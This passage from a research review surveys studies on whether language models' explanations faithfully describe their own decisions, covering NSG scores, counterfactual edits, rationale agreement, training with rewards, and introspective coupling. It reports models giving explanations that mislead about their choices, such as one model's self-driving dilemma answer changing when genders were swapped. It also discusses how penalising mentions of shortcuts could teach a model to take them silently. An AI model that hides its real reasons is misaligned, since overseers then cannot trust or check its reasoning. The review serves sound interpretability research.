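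No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that tests of faithfulness often ignore this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of the possible score in each case.

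Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 15.1% of those from the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

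The models may have been poor at describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding a bias as this result seems to suggest. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were the most likely to make an explanation misleading, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference.

### What another model could have written

An explanation can also help a predictor without describing the model's decision. A sentence about chest pain and age might help because most models, like most doctors, consider both when they judge heart disease. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG in per cent, averaged over the top three models in each family.

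| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were always more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some private knowledge of their decisions. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was something that models share. One would expect this if the models had learned to explain from similar text.

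The remaining advantage is small but probably real. Some of it could come from the models' hidden reasoning, which the other models didn't have access to. The Gemma models had no hidden reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points.

Mayne and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 and report that faithfulness may increase during post-training. If so, post-training improves how accurately explanations describe the model's decisions, as well as their style and frequency.

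### Editing a text to change the answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would change it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had a model label a text, edit the text as little as possible to change that label, and then label the edited version. If the label stayed the same, the model had mispredicted its own behaviour.

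Ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families were tested on film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of edits that changed the label. Over the six doublings from 1 to 64 billion parameters, this trend amounts to 72 points.

Mayne and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Scores rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among commercial models. They suggest size helps only up to a modest level of ability. Kalyvas and colleagues tested only open models, many of them small, so the two studies mostly agree about the kind of model both examined.

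The tests also measure different skills. A model can change its label for a film review by replacing "terrible" with "superb", an edit that would change almost any competent model's label. This requires understanding film reviews and following the instruction, but no specific self-knowledge. Larger models are better at both, so their flip rate should rise even if their self-knowledge does not. General competence raises the NSG less, because the NSG subtracts what a predictor can guess without the explanation.

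### Comparing models' reasons with people's

Larger models also chose edits that people would find more sensible. Kalyvas and colleagues calculated the share of each model's edits that fell within passages annotators had marked as evidence for the label. The correlation between this share and model size was 0.78.

Brandl and Eberle (2024) made a similar comparison in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, using explanations that list words from the text. In a later revision of the paper, they asked four instruction-tuned models for the words that supported a correct classification. They measured agreement with annotators by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

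For short English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles about forced labour, it varied with what the model had to detect. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which words such as "hours" can indicate, but only from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability. For claims about the climate, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The annotators hardly agreed with each other on these claims, with an average kappa of 0.36, so the low scores are weak evidence against the models.

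Brandl and Eberle then tested whether the chosen words mattered to the models by masking them a few at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the models' choices lowered it at least as much as masking the annotators' choices, especially when they had masked less than a tenth of the text. A model's list of words can therefore be a better guide to its decision than a person's, even where the two disagree.

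However, the researchers had chosen the masking order by searching for the words with the greatest effect. Masking the models' words in random order had a smaller effect. So the models' lists did include influential words, but part of the original effect came from the search. The test also can't be applied directly to free-text reasons, such as the point that people meet friends to enjoy themselves, because the words in those reasons may not appear in the question.

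### Rewarding accurate explanations

Because annotated rationales can't show what determined a model's answer, Cheah and colleagues based their training on the model's own behaviour. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. They then insert the word "secretly". If the model now chooses "to take credit", the word changed its decision, and the explanation it gives after the answer should mention that word.

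During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if the inserted text changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, or if the text did neither and went unmentioned, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored the trained model by the correlation between whether the text changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, using a test set in which the text changed the answer for half of the items. A model that mentioned the text in 80% of the cases where it changed the answer and 20% of the others would score 0.6.

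Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, which had both scored close to zero before training. With inserted words like "secretly", the scores rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With planted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, they rose to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used supervised training to teach the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose to between 0.54 and 0.66. (For planted opinions, the paper gives identical scores for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error.) But when asked to explain their answers, these models still gave generic reasons and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected them. A model can evidently learn to recognise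 an influence on its answer without learning to mention it in its explanation.

The rewarded models also gave more faithful explanations on datasets they had not trained on, with scores of up to 0.691. But the improvement mostly did not carry over to a different kind of insertion. After training on single words, Llama scored only 0.178 on planted opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer.

Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues recorded before training which insertions mattered, and didn't update the records. Training changes a model's decisions, so by the end the model may have been learning to explain the choices of an earlier version of itself.

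### Explanations that keep up with the model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if they removed a hint from the question. The labels came from the model's answers before training and stayed fixed.

Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The training label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B in both cases, the accurate reply is that removing the hint would change nothing, but a model that only imitated its training data would still predict a change.

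The researchers minimised

L = −E[log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term trains the model to give the fixed explanation e in reply to a question q about the hint. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences between the trained model's ordinary answers and those of the original model, p₀.

The penalty reduced the change in the model's answers but didn't eliminate it. When the original model's behaviour and the trained model's behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its own behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit posts, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own.

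A plausible reason is that the model learned to reuse the computation that produces its answers. To say what it would answer without the hint, it could work out that answer with its current weights, which may be easier than memorising thousands of old results. Its explanations would then change when its weights changed.

To look for signs of this inside the network, the researchers copied internal activations from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This result weakens the argument that a model can't report on its decisions because its answers and explanations come from the same process. Here, sharing a process seems to have made the explanations more accurate.

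The model could also explain behaviour it had just learned. Guo, Ruis and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions, without explanations, during the same training. For 90.5% of those answers, it correctly described how hints affected them.

They also replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which matched Qwen's for only 53% of the questions. The trained Qwen model's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. So labels from one model can be of some use to another, contrary to what Cheah and colleagues' argument suggests, but they work less well than the model's own.

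Guo, Ruis and colleagues think that the labels must stay close enough to the model's current behaviour during training, although some of their results with different learning rates count against this. Each model also learned to answer only one type of question about one type of influence, which is a much narrower task than explaining in free text why it chose "have fun".

### Does a model know itself better than others can?

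If a model has access to some information about its own decisions that other models lack, it should explain those decisions better than another model trained on the same evidence. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal processes did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those processes, including more capable ones.

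In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for behaviour that arises in ordinary use. They had an AI agent look for unexpected responses and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 descriptions of a short piece of code. After the agent renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

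The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on planted hints, which this training did not include. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no special training, did about as well as the trained models.

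Written explanations improved less. After training on the agent's explanations, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was right 68% of the time about whether a hint had influenced it, up from 59%, but the 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. For other kinds of behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

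The disagreement over whether models have inside knowledge of themselves may depend on what they have to explain. A model's internal processes are hard to see from outside, but anyone can learn from examples that a model relies too heavily on variable names. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting the randomness setting used to generate their own text than the setting used for other models' text.

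However, an explanation can be faithful without inside knowledge of how the model decided. If Gemma wrote that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, that would be correct even if it had inferred this from general facts about language models. Inside knowledge would matter most for decisions whose causes outside experiments can't reveal.

### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

Training could also make written reasoning less faithful, depending on what it rewards. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

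Cheah and colleagues compared each explanation with the model's behaviour, so the model lost its reward if it left out a real influence. Even so, their trained models wrote shorter explanations, particularly when the explanations didn't mention the inserted text. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention something that had no influence, but the researchers warn that it may also leave out context people need to check a model's reasoning.
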